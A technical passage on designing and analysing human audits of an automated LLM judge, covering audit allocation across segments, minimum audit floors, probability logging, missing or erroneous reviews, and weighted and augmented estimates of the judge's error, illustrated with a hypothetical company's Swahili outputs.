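The company cannot calculate σ before it has audits, and estimating it from the judge's own confidence could leave a segment with too few audits to reveal the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's confidence scores for Swahili imply a spread of 0.05. Neyman's rule would then give Swahili three audits. If the true mean were 0.60, all three would come out right in about one month in five, and the company would see nothing wrong.

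Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of allocation in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data that people had already labelled in full. In simulations, they hid the labels, revealed only those that a sampling rule selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the value calculated from all the labels. Their largest test used AttributedQA, in which 19 systems answer the same 1,000 questions and cite evidence for their answers. People had judged whether the evidence supported each answer, and AutoAIS provided the automatic scores.

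For each system, Liu and colleagues sorted the 1,000 answers by score into ten groups of 100 and allowed 250 human labels. The baseline took 25 labels from every group. The score-guided rule used Neyman's formula with at least two labels per group. It set each group's σ to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the group's average score, so σ was almost zero when m was close to 0 or 1. Both rules averaged the human labels in the same way, so any difference in error came from the allocation.

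The score-guided rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%.

In the best case, people had given the same verdict on every answer within each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so a few labels were enough there and the rule put the rest to better use. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost exactly 1, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five. But people had accepted only 77% of its answers. A group of 100 answers with n labels contributes to the squared error in proportion to 1/n − 1/100. Cutting n from 25 to five raises this from 0.03 to 0.19, so the group's contribution grew more than sixfold. About a quarter of possible samples of five would contain no rejected answer.

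The minimum of two labels per group was too low to prevent this. A minimum of 12, about half the even share, would have limited the increase in that group's contribution to a factor of about 2.4.

The result might not carry over to general-purpose language models acting as judges, because AutoAIS is not one. Liu and colleagues also used two such judges, from the Mistral and Qwen model families, on three sets of human preferences between pairs of answers. There the score-guided rule had smaller effects in both directions, from a 7% cut in squared error to a 4% rise. When they artificially made the scores more confident, the error rose in 26 of the 27 pairings of a scorer with a dataset or system. Making the scores less confident reduced the error in 20. Overconfidence is therefore a plausible cause of the harm, although making the scores less confident also moved most allocations closer to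 an even spread, which may explain part of the improvement.

### The case for an even rate within score groups

Liu and colleagues recommend that teams with judge scores but no relevant past human labels sort outputs into five to ten groups by score and audit the same share of each. Small budgets may need fewer groups. The estimate combines the average human label from each group, weighted by the group's size.

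This method still benefits from the judge, because every sample contains high-scoring and low-scoring outputs in the right proportions. On the preference data, squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the score groups, and for one AttributedQA system it was almost three times as high. A bad judge does little harm, since grouping by score made practically no difference when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random.

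An allocation rule can improve most of the estimates and still make a decision worse. With 250 labels per system, score-guided allocation failed to pick the best of the 19 systems in 2.8% of simulations, compared with 0.9% for the even rate. With 100 labels per system, the failure rates were 14.2% and 10.1%.

Within a segment, auditing the same percentage of answers from each score group works well. If the judge accepts 900 Swahili answers and rejects 100, the 60 Swahili audits would include 54 accepted answers and six rejected ones. Each segment still needs its own minimum, because auditing an even 2% of answers across the company would give Swahili only 20 audits.

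The company could also combine the two ideas and ignore σ, which removes the risk of estimating it badly. It would audit 60 Swahili outputs and spread the other 1,940 audits evenly over the remaining segments. The standard error of the overall mean would be only 0.8% above Neyman's minimum. This is probably the best choice for a company that has just started auditing.

### Mixing a targeted rule with an even one

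A company with a judge that is very good on some outputs and poor on others has more to gain from targeting, and researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage when the targeting is wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed mixing the targeted rule with an even one:

π = (1 − τ) × targeted probability + τ × average audit rate

They did so because a model's estimated uncertainty is sometimes near zero where its error is large, and a targeted rule then gives those items tiny audit probabilities and enormous weights. Any τ above zero puts a lower limit on π. An evaluator who has past labels can choose the τ that would have minimized the variance on them. Without past labels, Zrnic and Candès used 0.5 when labels arrived one at a time.

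With τ = 0.5, the mixed rule would partly correct the company's mistake about Swahili, raising the segment's audits from 3 to about 12, halfway to the even share of 20. But the rule guarantees each segment only τ times the average rate, or 1% here. Since τ can't exceed 1, no mixture can guarantee Swahili more than 20 audits, so the company needs the separate floor to reach 60.

Their ideal targeted rule also differs slightly from Neyman's. It makes π proportional to the root mean square of Y − F, which includes the average gap as well as the variation around it. In their design, each output is drawn for audit independently, so the number of audits in a segment varies by chance. If the judge's scores are 0.30 too high on average, each extra or missing audit shifts the estimate. Under this rule, Swahili would get about 38 audits instead of 32.

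The right amount of caution depends on how good the uncertainty scores are, so a τ chosen by habit may not suit them. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes a method that uses the data to estimate the variance at each point on a path of rules between the targeted one and the even one, then picks the rule with the lowest estimate.

That estimate relies on a prediction of the judge's errors, which may be wrong. If the same prediction were used both to set the targeted rule and to evaluate it, the targeted rule would always come out best. Li and colleagues therefore allow the predicted errors to be wrong by up to a set total amount, and choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. When there are few labels to learn from, the chosen rule is closer to the even rate.

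Three text-labelling tasks used the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-4o reported in its answers. Auditing in proportion to its stated doubt often gave wide intervals, because overconfident answers had very low audit probabilities. The robust rule was essentially never worse than either the targeted or the even rule, and was sometimes clearly better than both.

The theoretical guarantee that the method is never worse holds only for large samples, and only if it finds the right point on the path. Li and colleagues add that allowing for too much or too little error can leave the rule too close to the even rate or too far from it. Their recommended path also multiplies the two rules instead of adding them, so an output with a targeted probability of zero stays at zero until the rule becomes completely even. Halfway along this path, the misjudged Swahili segment would get about eight audits, compared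 with 12 from simple mixing.

### Targeting the figure that the company wants

All the rules so far minimise the error of one overall mean. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces a method, OPAL, that optimises for other figures as well. OPAL also fits a smooth curve relating audit probability to uncertainty, rather than assuming that audit probability should rise in a straight line. It chooses the curve with the lowest estimated variance that stays within the budget.

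The main illustration of OPAL uses chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. The comparison is an odds ratio, so an imprecise estimate for either group makes the ratio imprecise. Each error adds more to the variance when the patient's group is smaller, so OPAL labels the smaller group at a higher rate, other things being equal. The resulting estimate was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen human labels without AI predictions.

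Swahili's share of the audits depends heavily on which figure the company wants to estimate. For the overall mean, Neyman's rule gives Swahili about two of every 100 audits split between it and routine English. If the company instead wanted to estimate how much worse the assistant is in Swahili than in routine English, the segments' shares of traffic would drop out of the formula. Audits would then be proportional to σ alone, and Swahili would get 63 of every 100.

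A company that cared only about the overall mean would have little reason to set a floor as high as 60 for Swahili. The floor is there to show how the judge performs in each segment, a second aim that Neyman's rule for the overall mean doesn't account for.

### Learning the spread from the audits

Past audits give a better estimate of σ than the judge's confidence does, if there are enough of them. Liu and colleagues tested a pilot that used about a fifth of the labels, divided evenly among the groups, to decide how to allocate the rest. This learned allocation did worse than the score-guided one on all 19 AttributedQA systems when each method averaged all its labels within a group. With 250 labels in total, the pilot had only about five per group, too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

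Averaging the learned and score-guided allocations beat the score-guided rule for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction in squared error of 7%, but it won only one of the eight tests on preference data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the pilot results influenced how much weight the pilot labels received. This makes averaging risky for anyone who needs a trustworthy interval.

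The robust rule beat an even-rate version of itself for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the even rate within score groups for only four. It controlled only the expected number of labels, and it used more labels than budgeted in about 48% of runs.

Gao and colleagues update their estimate of σ as labels arrive. Their method audits at an even rate until it has about 30 labels, then trains a model to predict how much human labels vary, given the judges' scores and any other facts known beforehand. It uses these predictions in the floored rule to set each new output's audit probability. The method requires a floor above zero, and the main experiments used a 5% floor and a 20% average audit rate. Its intervals stay valid however often the evaluator checks them, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

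One experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method, a version of the robust rule, needed about 1,100. This 21% reduction does not show whether a floor helps, because the competing methods also kept every audit probability above zero.

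The audit rule may not account for most of the benefit either. In simulations, the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than an even rate when everything else stayed the same. Under an even rate, the method's way of calculating intervals needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference, though at a slightly different target width. Auditing where the judges were unsure worked about as well as an even rate, and auditing where they disagreed was much worse.

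Gao and colleagues also simulated a shared blind spot. On about 8% of the items, all three simulated judges responded in reverse to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels. The intervals for the overall mean still met their 95% guarantee, and the method still needed the fewest labels. With 10,000 items and a 5% floor, people would audit at least 40 of the roughly 800 affected items on average, however confident the judges were. The experiment supports using a floor to protect the overall figure, but it did not measure the judge gap on the affected items separately, so it does not show how well 40 audits would have revealed the problem.

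### What a floor costs

A sceptical manager might say that floors waste audits, since they put some where the formula finds them least useful. The waste is easy to calculate. If n* is the number of audits that Neyman's rule gives a segment and n is the number it actually gets, then

relative increase in variance = (1/total audits) × sum over segments of (n − n*)²/n

For Swahili, (60 − 32)²/60 is about 13, and the other segments add almost nothing. Dividing by 2,000 gives a 0.65% increase in variance, which corresponds to the 0.3% increase in standard error mentioned earlier. The company could have had the same precision with 1,987 optimally allocated audits, so the floor loses it 13 audits' worth of precision a month, or $2.60 at 20 cents per audit.

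Because n is in the denominator, auditing a segment too little raises the variance much more than auditing it too much. If allocating by the judge's confidence leaves Swahili with only three audits, the variance rises by about 13%, which is like losing 224 audits. So even a manager who cares only about the overall mean has a reason to keep the floor, unless the company is quite sure of its spreads.

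The complaint is stronger when there are many small segments. Suppose the company had 25 segments of 1,000 outputs and one large segment with the other 75,000, all with a spread of 0.3. Sixty audits in each small segment would use 1,500 of the 2,000, leaving 500 for the large one. The standard error of the overall mean would be about 50% higher than if the company audited 2% of every segment. Managers would have to decide which segments they need to know about every month, and could rotate or combine the others.

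### When zero audits is safe

Zrnic and Candès point out that an output on which the judge is exactly right would ideally have an audit probability of zero, because auditing it cannot improve the estimate. In practice, nobody knows which outputs those are. A judge's confidence only predicts that σ is small, and the top group in AttributedQA shows how wrong that prediction can be. An audit probability of zero is safe when the evaluator can prove that the missing label cannot affect the answer.

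The BANKING77 test of Ao and colleagues, which compared four combinations of model and prompt, meets this standard. All four gave the same answer on 338 of the 385 queries, so the difference between any two of them has zero spread on those queries. An auditor can know this without trusting a judge, and setting a minimum audit rate for those queries would waste labels.

The 338 queries can go unlabeled only if the goal is just to pick the winning combination. They are 88% of the total, so without their labels, the winning combination's accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 0.88 wide.

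When the invented company compares two versions of its assistant on the same messages, it could use the same exemption and skip auditing every message to which both versions give the same reply, word for word. Equal judge scores would not justify skipping a message, because two different Swahili replies can both score 0.90 when only one is right. When the company goes back to estimating how often its assistant is right, the skipped messages need their minimum audit rate again.

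## Drawing the audits and recording the probabilities

Suppose the invented company adopts the simple plan, with 60 audits a month for Swahili and the other 1,940 spread evenly over all other outputs. Each Swahili output then has a 6% chance of being audited, and each other output has a 1.96% chance. When the company computes its estimates, it will count each audited output 1/π times, where π is that output's audit probability, so the estimates can be right only if audits happen at the recorded rates.

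### The order of the steps

For each output, the company's software should:

1. save the output and the judge score, and leave both unchanged from then on
2. assign the segment
3. compute π from the allocation rule
4. raise π to the segment's floor if it is lower
5. generate a random number between 0 and 1, and select the output if the number is no higher than π
6. log all of this, whether or not it selected the output
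7. send selected outputs to a reviewer

In the design of Gao and colleagues, the random number must be independent of the output and its verified outcome.

Logging comes before the review because a log written afterward would show which outputs people read, not which ones the draw selected. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that makes choices such as which article a news site shows at the top, and stores the probability of each choice at the moment of choosing. Other systems commonly have the same fault as a late audit log, because they record only what comes out at the end of the pipeline. At MSN, for example, editors sometimes lock an article in place, and a typical log would show the editors' choice instead of the system's.

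### Independent draws and fixed quotas

Step 5 treats each output separately, so the company can run it as outputs arrive, but the number of audits varies. With 1,000 Swahili outputs at 6%, the count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 7.5. In most months, the Swahili count would fall between about 45 and 75, and the total for all segments would fall between about 1,910 and 2,090.

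Alternatively, the company can set a fixed quota. It waits until the month ends, lists the 1,000 Swahili outputs and picks exactly 60 at random, so π is 60/1,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* samples this way within groups of outputs. This fixes the number of audits, but the list has to be complete, because an output missing from it has no chance of an audit.

A fixed daily quota can push the audit probability π below the floor. If the company audits two Swahili outputs a day, π is 10% on a day with 20 outputs but 4% on a day with 50. Auditing 6% of each day's outputs, rounded up, avoids this but requires a few extra audits.

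Sometimes two draws can select the same output. Say the company adds a second, independent draw of 10% of high-risk Swahili outputs. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, combines such draws by multiplying the chances of being missed:

π = 1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.10) = 15.4%

The combined figure applies to every high-risk Swahili output, including those that the first draw had already selected.

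### The log

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Segment and version of the segment definitions | Swahili, definitions 3 |
| Judge version and judge score | Judge 7, 0.90 |
| Rule that set π, with its version | 6% Swahili, 1.96% elsewhere, rule 2 |
| Audit probability (π) | 0.06 |
| Random number and result of the draw | 0.041, selected |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 14 |
| Dates of request and return | 3 March, 9 March |
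| Status | Completed |
| Verified outcome | 0 |

The first five rows need an entry for all 100,000 outputs, and the other rows need one only for the outputs that the draw selected. Versions matter because a new judge may have a different gap, and because "Swahili" may cover different outputs after someone changes the language detector. Ao and colleagues want the rule on record so that others can check each logged probability against what the company knew when it made the decision. Others can also use the random number to check whether the draw selected an audited output. If the number was 0.3 and π was 0.06, for example, it did not.

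### A monthly coverage table

With this log, the company can compare what it planned with what happened. Here is one hypothetical month:

| Segment | Outputs | Floor | Lowest π logged | Planned audits | Selected | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine English | 80,000 | 0.5% | 1.96% | 1,568 | 1,541 | 1,519 |
| High-risk English | 12,000 | 0.5% | 1.96% | 235 | 218 | 213 |
| Spanish | 7,000 | 0.86% | 1.96% | 137 | 96 | 94 |
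| Swahili | 1,000 | 6% | 6% | 60 | 57 | 34 |
| All | 100,000 | | | 2,000 | 1,912 | 1,860 |

The company completed 93% of its planned audits, which sounds healthy, but two segments have problems.

A logged π below the floor would be a fault in the rule, and nobody would need statistics to see it. There is none here. The harder case is a floor that holds in the log and fails in practice. For independent draws, the number selected should differ from the plan by about

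√(sum of π(1 − π) over the segment's outputs)

For high-risk English this is 15, so a shortfall of 17 is unremarkable. For Spanish it is 11.6, and the shortfall of 41 is 3.5 times as large. Chance would produce so few selections about once in 9,000 months. (With fixed quotas, any difference between planned and selected is a fault.)

Suppose an engineer finds that the draw software ignored 2,000 outputs with the language code for Mexican Spanish. These outputs had no chance of being audited, although their logged probability was 1.96%. At that rate, the other 5,000 outputs would yield 98 audits on average, which fits the 96 in the table. If the company still has the 2,000 outputs, it can draw from them now at 1.96%. Otherwise, it has to report that the month's audits didn't cover them.

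Checking four segments every month means 48 comparisons a year. An alarm at two standard deviations would flag a harmless shortfall about once a year, and one at three standard deviations about once in 15 years.

Companies that run online experiments make the same comparison when they check the number of users in each version of a website against the number they meant to assign. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, point out that the usual chi-squared test is valid if the counts are checked only once. Their alternative updates the odds that the counts come from shares other than the intended ones. If an evaluator raises the alarm only when those odds reach 20 to 1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often they check. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) found that with millions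 of users, a standard test almost always flags differences as trivial as 0.1%, so its own test ignores deviations below a set size.

A count can also look right even when the selection was not random. The human audit in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* took the first rows of each list. In one list, five of the seven confirmed cases of abuse aimed at the assistant were in the 22 rows that the auditor checked. The paper calculated that this would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.005) and concluded that the judge's perfect agreement with the auditor on those rows was not representative.

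### Selected but not completed

The Swahili draw worked, but reviewers completed only 34 of the 57 audits. In the other segments they completed 98%.

Missing audits do most harm when reviewers skip the hard cases. Of 57 Swahili answers drawn for audit, about 34 would be right and 23 wrong. Suppose the reviewer completes 27 of the right ones but only 7 of the wrong ones, perhaps because confirming an error takes longer. The audited mean is then 27/34, or 0.79, while the true mean is 0.60. The log records a 6% audit probability for every answer, but the probability of a completed audit is about 4.8% for right answers and 1.8% for wrong ones. The company can't calculate either figure without the missing verdicts.

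The best fix is to get those verdicts. A second reviewer can take all 23 answers or a random half of them. If the reviewer takes half, each answer in that half has a π of about 3% and counts about 33 times. The company can also make skipping harder by having the software present audits one at a time in random order, so that whatever the reviewer finishes is close to a random sample of the segment. A "cannot tell" option is better than a skip button because it leaves a record. Farahat handles undecided records by calculating the result under two assumptions about them and reporting both results.

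If the review tool closes audit requests after two weeks, it will mostly close the slow ones, which are unlikely to be a random subset. The company should switch off the expiry or reassign the requests.

Cases that managers add by hand, such as answers with late complaints, have no audit probability, so they stay out of the weighted estimate. If the random draw also selected one of these answers, it stays in with its logged π. Including the others can bias the estimate. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one annotator checked 100 responses drawn uniformly at random and 50 chosen from particular categories. The paper reports 93% agreement with the automated labels on the random sample and 60% on 25 of the chosen responses. Pooling all 150 would have given 89%, which doesn't estimate agreement for any population.

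When a manager removes a selected case, the company should count it as missing, not as unselected. Software can also remove cases. Lindon and Malek cite an experiment in which data processing accidentally dropped users, with a probability that depended on their results.

If nobody on the staff can read a language, items in that language have a real audit probability of zero, so the company should report them as unaudited until it finds a reviewer.

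### Late audits and backlogs

Some of the 23 missing audits may only be late. Ao and colleagues allow for this by counting a pending audit as zero for now and widening the interval for the judge gap, in each direction, by

P / (pN)

where P is the number of pending audits, p the floor and N the number of outputs. Each weighted Y − F lies between −1/p and 1/p, so one pending audit can move the average by at most 1/(pN). The guarantee holds even if wrong answers take longer to review than right ones.

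For Swahili the extra width is 23/(0.06 × 1,000), or 0.38, about three times the half-width that the company planned for. The company can get better bounds by using the judge scores. If the judge gave all 23 pending answers 0.90, each pending Y − F must lie between −0.90 and +0.10. The 34 completed audits contribute −0.06 to the estimated gap, so the estimate with all 57 audits would be between −0.41 and −0.02. This range does not include sampling error.

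The extra width shrinks over time only if the audits come back. If 40% of Swahili audits never come back, the extra width stays near 0.4 no matter how many months of data the company pools.

A fixed waiting period also helps. Agarwal and colleagues saw that fast clicks on clickbait could temporarily bias their system, so they hold every result for the same length of time before using it. The company could likewise publish March's figures at the end of April.

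Requesting more audits can make the delay worse. Ao and colleagues simulated a search for the best of four systems in which audits wait in a queue. A right answer takes a reviewer one unit of time and a wrong answer five. Each run ended when the evidence identified a system within 0.05 of the best, or after 20,000 outputs. When outputs arrived quickly, the number of successful runs out of 200 was:

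| Share of outputs audited | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 165 | 183 |
| 70% | 16 | 200 |
| 100% | 0 | 169 |

Auditing everything created almost three times as much work as one reviewer could do, and left about 13,000 audits pending on average. The method probably exaggerates the damage, since it leaves out any result that came after a system's first pending audit. But with any method, a queue that grows faster than reviewers can clear it delays the evidence.

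If the company's only Swahili reader can manage 34 audits a month, a 6% floor adds about 26 audits to the backlog every month. A 3% floor would require about 30, which the reader can finish. The half-width would rise from 0.13 to 0.18, but that is far better than requesting 60 audits and having the reader complete only the easy ones.

### Errors in the audits themselves

A completed audit can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, from October 2026, treats reviewers the way it treats judges. Let s_H be the share of right answers that a reviewer accepts and α_H the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. The share of answers that the reviewer marks as right is then off by

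α_H(1 − θ) − (1 − s_H)θ

If a good reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the audited mean in Swahili, where θ is 0.60, is too low by only 0.01 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In routine English, where θ is 0.91, the mean is too low by 0.04. The company would measure a judge gap of −0.05 in routine English instead of −0.01, and more audits would not correct this error.

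Now suppose the Swahili reviewer is less reliable and accepts 25% of wrong answers. The audited mean becomes 0.67, and the measured gap is −0.23 instead of −0.30. If r is the audited mean, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recovers the true one with

θ = (r − α_H) / (s_H − α_H)

which here gives (0.67 − 0.25)/0.70 = 0.60. Dividing by 0.70 also makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

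The correction requires the reviewer's own error rates in that segment. The paper's formula for groups of outputs assumes these rates are the same in every group, which is doubtful when different people review different languages. Correcting the Swahili figure with the English reviewer's rates would give 0.69, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

To learn the rates, the company would need a set of Swahili answers that experts have already graded definitively. If that set contained 30 wrong answers, uncertainty about α_H alone would give the corrected mean a standard error of about 0.045, and further audits by the same reviewer would not reduce it. If the company knows nothing about the reviewer's reliability, it cannot determine the true mean from one review per answer without further assumptions.

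Preventing errors probably takes less work than correcting them. Farahat, who audited a language model's labels of remote jobs, had two readers code each record independently, quote the deciding phrase and settle disagreements by a written rule. The readers did not see the model's label or the salary. When a person read postings with the salary visible, their verdicts varied with pay about three times as steeply as in blind reading, although Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive. The equivalent for the company is to hide the judge score from reviewers. One of Farahat's two readers was a language model, which is riskier when the aim is to check a judge, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

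## Estimating the judge gap in each segment

Once the company has completed the audits and recorded each answer's audit probability, it can estimate the judge gap in each segment. Suppose the judge scores all 1,000 Swahili answers at 0.90 but marks 100 of them as low-confidence. The company raises the audit probability of those 100 to 36% and leaves the other 900 at the 6% floor.

| Swahili answers | Outputs | π | Audits | Average Y − F | Weight per audit (1/π) |
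|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look uncertain | 100 | 36% | 36 | −0.12 | 2.8 |
| Look safe | 900 | 6% | 54 | −0.32 | 16.7 |
| All | 1,000 | | 90 | | |

The true gap is 0.1 × (−0.12) + 0.9 × (−0.32) = −0.30. The plain average of the 90 audits is

[36 × (−0.12) + 54 × (−0.32)] / 90 = −0.24

Answers that look uncertain are 10% of the outputs but 40% of the audits. The judge overrates them less than it overrates other answers, so the unweighted average over audited answers makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

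### Why more audits do not correct a plain average

If the company doubled both audit probabilities, it would get 180 audits with the same average of −0.24 and a narrower interval around the wrong value. The size of the error is

plain average − true gap = covariance of π and (Y − F) / average π

For Swahili this is 0.0054/0.09, or 0.06. It is zero only when audit probability and judge error are uncorrelated within the segment. Targeted auditing usually makes them correlated, because its purpose is to find outputs where the judge errs more than usual.

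The second part of Ao and colleagues' first theorem proves that comparing the plain averages of audited outcomes can lead to the wrong choice between two systems. In their example, the judge's scores for both systems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people audit every output that scores above 0.5. Suppose they also audit one in ten of the rest. For system 1, the verified outcome always equals the judge score, so the true mean is 0.5. For system 2, the verified outcome is 1 when the score is 0.5 or lower and 1 minus the score otherwise, so the true mean is 0.625. The averages of the audited outcomes tend towards 0.70 for system 1 and 0.32 for system 2, so as audits accumulate, the evaluator becomes more certain that system 1 is better, even though its true mean is lower.

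Averaging Y − F instead of Y gives the right answer for system 1, where the judge is always correct, but the wrong answer, 0.11, for system 2.

Even a weak correlation between which responses are sampled and how they are rated can bias an estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated 68,371 responses from language models. They sampled responses that the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. At a 5% sampling budget, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Correcting with a judge's scores does not help, because the judge's errors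 on the sampled responses are also unrepresentative.

### The weighted estimate

Write A = 1 for an audited output and A = 0 for any other, and N for the number of outputs in the segment. The weighted estimate is

estimated gap = (1/N) × sum over all outputs of (A/π)(Y − F)

For Swahili, the 36 audits of uncertain answers stand for 100 outputs and the other 54 stand for 900:

[100 × (−0.12) + 900 × (−0.32)] / 1,000 = −0.30

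A real month's estimate would scatter around −0.30. When the company draws each output independently, it can estimate the standard error as

(1/N) × √(sum over audited outputs of (1 − π)(Y − F)²/π²)

which comes to about 0.070 here. Some of that uncertainty is avoidable, because it comes from the varying number of audits and not from the auditors' verdicts.

### The augmented estimate

The company can reduce this uncertainty by replacing F with a better prediction of Y. Call the prediction m. It might be a formula that the company has fitted to earlier audits, such as a + λF, limited to values between 0 and 1. The augmented estimate of the true mean is

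(1/N) × sum over all outputs of [m + (A/π)(Y − m)]

Subtracting the mean judge score, which the company knows exactly, gives the gap.

This estimate is right on average even if m is wrong. An output has probability π of being audited, so its average contribution is m + π × (Y − m)/π = Y. Suppose a bad formula predicts 0.30 for every Swahili answer. The true means are 0.78 for the uncertain answers, which make up 10% of the total, and 0.58 for the rest, so the audits add 0.48 and 0.28 on average. The estimate therefore averages 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.60, the true mean.

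A better prediction makes the estimate more precise:

| Prediction used for each Swahili answer | Average estimate of the true mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 if it looks uncertain, 0.58 if not | 0.60 | 0.059 |
| The judge score, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.091 |

Using the best of these predictions instead of the judge score cuts the variance by about 29%, as much as 40% more audits would.

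The prediction for an output must not use that output's own audit. If a model had memorised every audited verdict, Y − m would be zero for every audited output, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would be just the average prediction. Ao and colleagues avoid this by fixing m before each draw, using only audits that have already come back. Ameur and colleagues instead divide the outputs into groups and predict each group from audits of the others.

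The company should also fit λ, the weight on the proxy score, as results from Kawano and colleagues show. They took 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types and estimated how often Microsoft's phi-4 model answered each type correctly from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type. Their proxy score was whether a weaker model had answered the same question correctly, which had a correlation of 0.31 with phi-4's result. Using this score at full weight (λ = 1) gave a typical error of 0.106 per task type, compared with 0.082 when they ignored it. Fitting λ lowered the weight to about a third and the error to 0.080.

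### What the floor adds to learning

The audits required by the floor let the company detect bad predictions. Suppose the company audited only the 100 uncertain Swahili answers. It would find that 78% are right, and a model trained on those audits might predict 0.78 for the other 900. If it did, the company would have no audits of those 900 to correct the prediction, and would report a gap of −0.12.

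With a 6% floor, auditors also read about 54 of the safe-looking answers, and their verdicts on these average 0.20 below the prediction. Weighting this gap gives a correction of 0.9 × (−0.20) = −0.18, which lowers the estimate from 0.78 to the true 0.60. The same 54 audits can then be used to train a better model for the next month.

The floor also limits each audit's weight, here to 16.7. Ao and colleagues show that each output's augmented contribution lies between 1 − 1/p and 1/p, whatever model supplies the prediction.

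### One correction for four agents

In the four-agent comparison mentioned earlier, Ameur and colleagues tested the same correction for all four agents. The agents produce different kinds of runs, and the judge's accuracy depends on the kind of run, so its accuracy can differ between agents even though it has no information about which agent it is grading. The correction used the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs, so a small calibration sample cannot explain the correction's failure.

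| Over 250 simulations | One correction for all agents | Uniform random audit | Audit targeted by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | Below 0.003 | Below 0.003 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.168 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Share of 95% intervals containing the truth | 0.016 | 0.939 | 0.950 |

The single correction never ranked the four agents correctly. Both audits, which used the augmented estimate, usually did. The data are semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say a test on real agents with live judges is still needed. The benchmark is good evidence that a single correction can fail badly, but it cannot show how often that happens in practice.

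The web-agent figures quoted earlier can illustrate this mechanism. One judge accepted 84% of successes in the shortest runs but 18% in the longest. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and always takes long runs, while agent B succeeds on 50% and always takes short ones. If the judge never accepts a failure, it passes 11% of A's runs and 42% of B's. Dividing both by the average acceptance rate, 51%, gives estimated success rates of 21% for A and 82% for B. B then appears to succeed almost four times as often as A, although its true success rate is lower.

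Taking a majority vote over several calls to the judge can widen the difference between segments. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting raises an acceptance rate that is already above 50% and lowers one that is below 50%. With three independent votes, a judge that accepts 88% of successes in short runs and 36% in long ones would accept 96% and 30% instead.

A panel of three judges can in theory replace the labels if the judges err independently, because each judge's accuracy can then be estimated from their pattern of agreement. In another of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, this method's mean error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the judges' errors became more alike. With a 10% random audit, the error stayed between 0.006 and 0.010.

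### From segments to an overall figure

To get an overall gap, the company multiplies each segment's estimate by the segment's share of outputs and adds the results. The shares have to come from the full list of outputs, not the audits. Swahili makes up 90 of the month's 2,030 audits, or 4%, but only 1% of traffic. Using audit shares as weights, together with the plain Swahili average, would give an overall gap of −0.026 instead of −0.019.

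The table assumes that each estimate equals the true gap and that the company uses a good prediction m in every segment.

| Segment | Share of outputs | Audits | Judge gap | 95% half-width for this segment alone | Half-width for 95% confidence in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine English | 0.80 | 1,568 | −0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| High-risk English | 0.12 | 235 | −0.04 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
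| Spanish | 0.07 | 137 | −0.04 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
| Swahili | 0.01 | 90 | −0.30 | 0.115 | 0.147 |

The company draws the audits in each segment separately, so one way to get an interval for the overall gap is to combine the four segments' standard errors. It squares each one, multiplies it by the square of the segment's share, adds the four results and takes the square root. The resulting standard error gives a half-width of 0.013 and an interval from −0.032 to −0.005.

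Section EC.6.1 of Ao and colleagues' companion uses a more cautious method. It fixes the shares in advance, computes an interval for every segment, and takes the share-weighted sums of the lower ends and of the upper ends. With K systems and J segments, each interval is allowed to fail with probability δ/(KJ), so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A segment with no audits is given its full possible range as its interval. With the half-widths in the last column, this method gives an overall half-width of 0.028 and an interval from −0.047 to +0.009. The interval is twice as wide because it allows for all four estimates being off in the same direction, but the company can quote the overall figure and every segment's figure together with 95% confidence.

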